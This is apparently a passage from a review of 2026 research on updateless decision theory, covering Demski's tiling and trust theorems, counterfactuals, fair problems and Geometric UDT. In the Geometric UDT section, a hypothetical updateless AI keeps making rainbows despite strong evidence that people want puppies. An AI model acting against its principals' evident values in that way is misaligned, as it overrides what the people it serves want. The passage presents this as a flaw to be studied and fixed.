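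Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, has looked for other replacements for logical counterfactuals. She suggested that an agent considering a different act should suppose that it has a different program, which involves no contradiction. She later decided that this worked less well than she had thought. She still endorses an account based on linear logic, in which a premise can be used up, and at least one reader of Dai's list found the account compelling.

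### When an agent can trust its successor

Since leaving MIRI, Demski has worked mainly on tiling. He treats it as a question about trust, where an agent trusts its later self if it would not change that self's decisions given the chance. The same mathematics might one day apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI. In the discussion of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he explained that the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose actions one cannot predict in detail.

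Earlier work at MIRI required an agent to prove that its successor's actions would be safe, and Löb's theorem made such proofs very hard to obtain. Demski and colleagues use expected utility instead. Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, both policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof takes only a few lines because the agent makes every decision at the start and so doesn't need to trust a later self.

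Dai's original UDT is more realistic, since the agent chooses one act at a time. It can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. It knows that this is the second round, and it believes that it pressed red in the first with probability *r*:

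- Pressing red: *r* × $5
- Pressing green: (1 − *r*) × $10

If *r* is above two-thirds, the agent presses red, although pressing green both times would have been better. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose whole policies.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove that the agent has no reason to rewrite itself if they rule out traps like this and make several other assumptions. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT but, unlike in the first theorem, need not know what that self will do. They make the very strong assumption that the agent already knows, or overestimates, how valuable its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also assume that each rewrite can change only one later decision. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed draft, claims to replace the assumption about the later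 choice's value with a condition that the agent can check for itself, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

In January 2026, Demski reported on the project in *Understanding Trust Project Update*. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats an agent rewriting itself as a special kind of act with guaranteed results, and instead lets any act have some chance of disrupting the agent's calculations. Demski called the change "an incremental improvement". He had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for more for 2027.

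Reflective oracles, which the Google group used in its 2025 theory of embedded agents, could supply much of the self-knowledge that these theorems need, but Demski rejects them for this purpose. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he compares them to prophecy, because an agent with such an oracle can foresee the result of any computation, including its own. Such an agent could easily trust its successor because it could foresee everything the successor would do, but no real agent has this ability. The Google group's results describe ideal agents, while Demski wants to know how a limited agent could have good grounds for trust.

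Some philosophers would question the standard itself. An agent can foresee that it will refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging and plan around that fact. It then never departs from its plans, so it is consistent in the usual academic sense, even though it would have liked to bind itself to pay. One commenter on Soto's essay thought that calling such an agent unstable came close to assuming the conclusion. Dai replied that the agent would still replace its own decision theory if it could. MIRI and its critics have long disagreed, in less technical terms, about whether that is a defect.

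In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski addresses friends who remained unconvinced. He proposes judging a decision theory by how it does on a problem, but only if the agent's beliefs match what then happens. By this test, the smoking lesion is an unfair problem for CDT. If every CDT agent smokes, the statistics that link smoking to cancer cannot hold among CDT agents, so the agent has been told something false about itself. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes the test, and an updateless agent does better on it. To one reader, the lesion problem seemed well defined and the transparent boxes contradictory.

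Demski also admits that UDT gives the best policy for each fair problem only when somebody supplies the agent's starting beliefs, and that no single choice of them is best for all problems. CDT and EDT do not need this addition. He does not know what a real agent's starting beliefs are, or which mathematical truths they should include. Soto and Dai had found the same gap in other ways.

### Agents that are unsure what to value

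Demski's *Geometric UDT* describes a difficulty that was not on Dai's list. In its example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Ordinarily the AI should wait until it knows, which is worth 95 on average.

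The answer changes if people also care about what the AI would have done in the world where their values were different. Each hypothesis then counts both worlds:

- Rainbows in both worlds: 0.5 × 200 = 100
- Puppies in both worlds: 0.5 × 180 = 90
- Whatever people turn out to value: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95

An updateless AI makes rainbows even after it has overwhelming evidence that people want puppies. Demski proposes a bargain between the two hypotheses, that people want rainbows and that they want puppies. The AI works out how much each hypothesis would get if the AI simply learned from the evidence. Among the policies that give both more than that, it chooses the one with the largest product of the two gains. Making only rainbows would give the puppy hypothesis nothing, so the AI can't choose that policy.

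The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other and the product can never rise above zero. One critic also thought that the AI had been right the first time: if people really care equally about both worlds, it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that people have true values, even if they cannot state them, and that his method serves those values better, whatever they are. The method is promising as a model of how an AI might learn what people want, but it is less satisfying as a defence of UDT because the agent has to abandon its honest starting beliefs for a set chosen to be fair.

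### Dai's list in 2026

None of this work has solved any of Dai's seven problems outright. It has done most for the ones about games and learning:

| Problem | What the newer work adds | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish values | Kosoy treats them as a disagreement between copies that should bargain | Restated |
| Commitment races | Soto explains them as a trade-off between commitment and learning | Restated |
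| Identical observers | Kosoy's theory gives definite but bizarre advice | Restated |
| The 2TDT-1CDT puzzle | A CDT agent could become a stubborn haggler at no cost | Partly answered, in a sketch |
| Game theory | Oesterheld and colleagues prove which outcomes learning agents can reach | Partly answered |
| Human beings | Kosoy suggests that people may have some unconscious access to their own "source code" | Almost untouched |
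| Logical counterfactuals | Oesterheld and colleagues do without them when decisions repeat | Partly answered |

Restating a problem is still useful. Researchers who know that a commitment race comes from letting one agent's choice depend on another's have a better idea of where to look for remedies, and Soto names safe Pareto improvements as a remedy that an AI could safely learn about early. But as of 2026, the theory gives the designer of an updateless agent little help in choosing its starting beliefs or deciding how long it should think.

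The researchers disagree about how much this amounts to. Kosoy thought her programme had made a lot of progress since Dai's problems first came up. Demski describes even the tiling results he hopes to prove next as "woefully unrealistic". He believes focused work could improve them significantly, though they have a long way to go before they yield advice for developers that isn't obvious. He attributes the shortage of people working on tiling partly to the expectation that AI will arrive first.

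Dai was not persuaded. He had not studied the mathematics of Kosoy's theory, and he noted that some people who had were less optimistic than she was. A reader who had seen little in his list in 2023 returned to it after working on how AIs might trade with others they can only simulate. The reader was unsure how well the individual examples had aged, but now agreed that decision theory was "very confusing and messed up".
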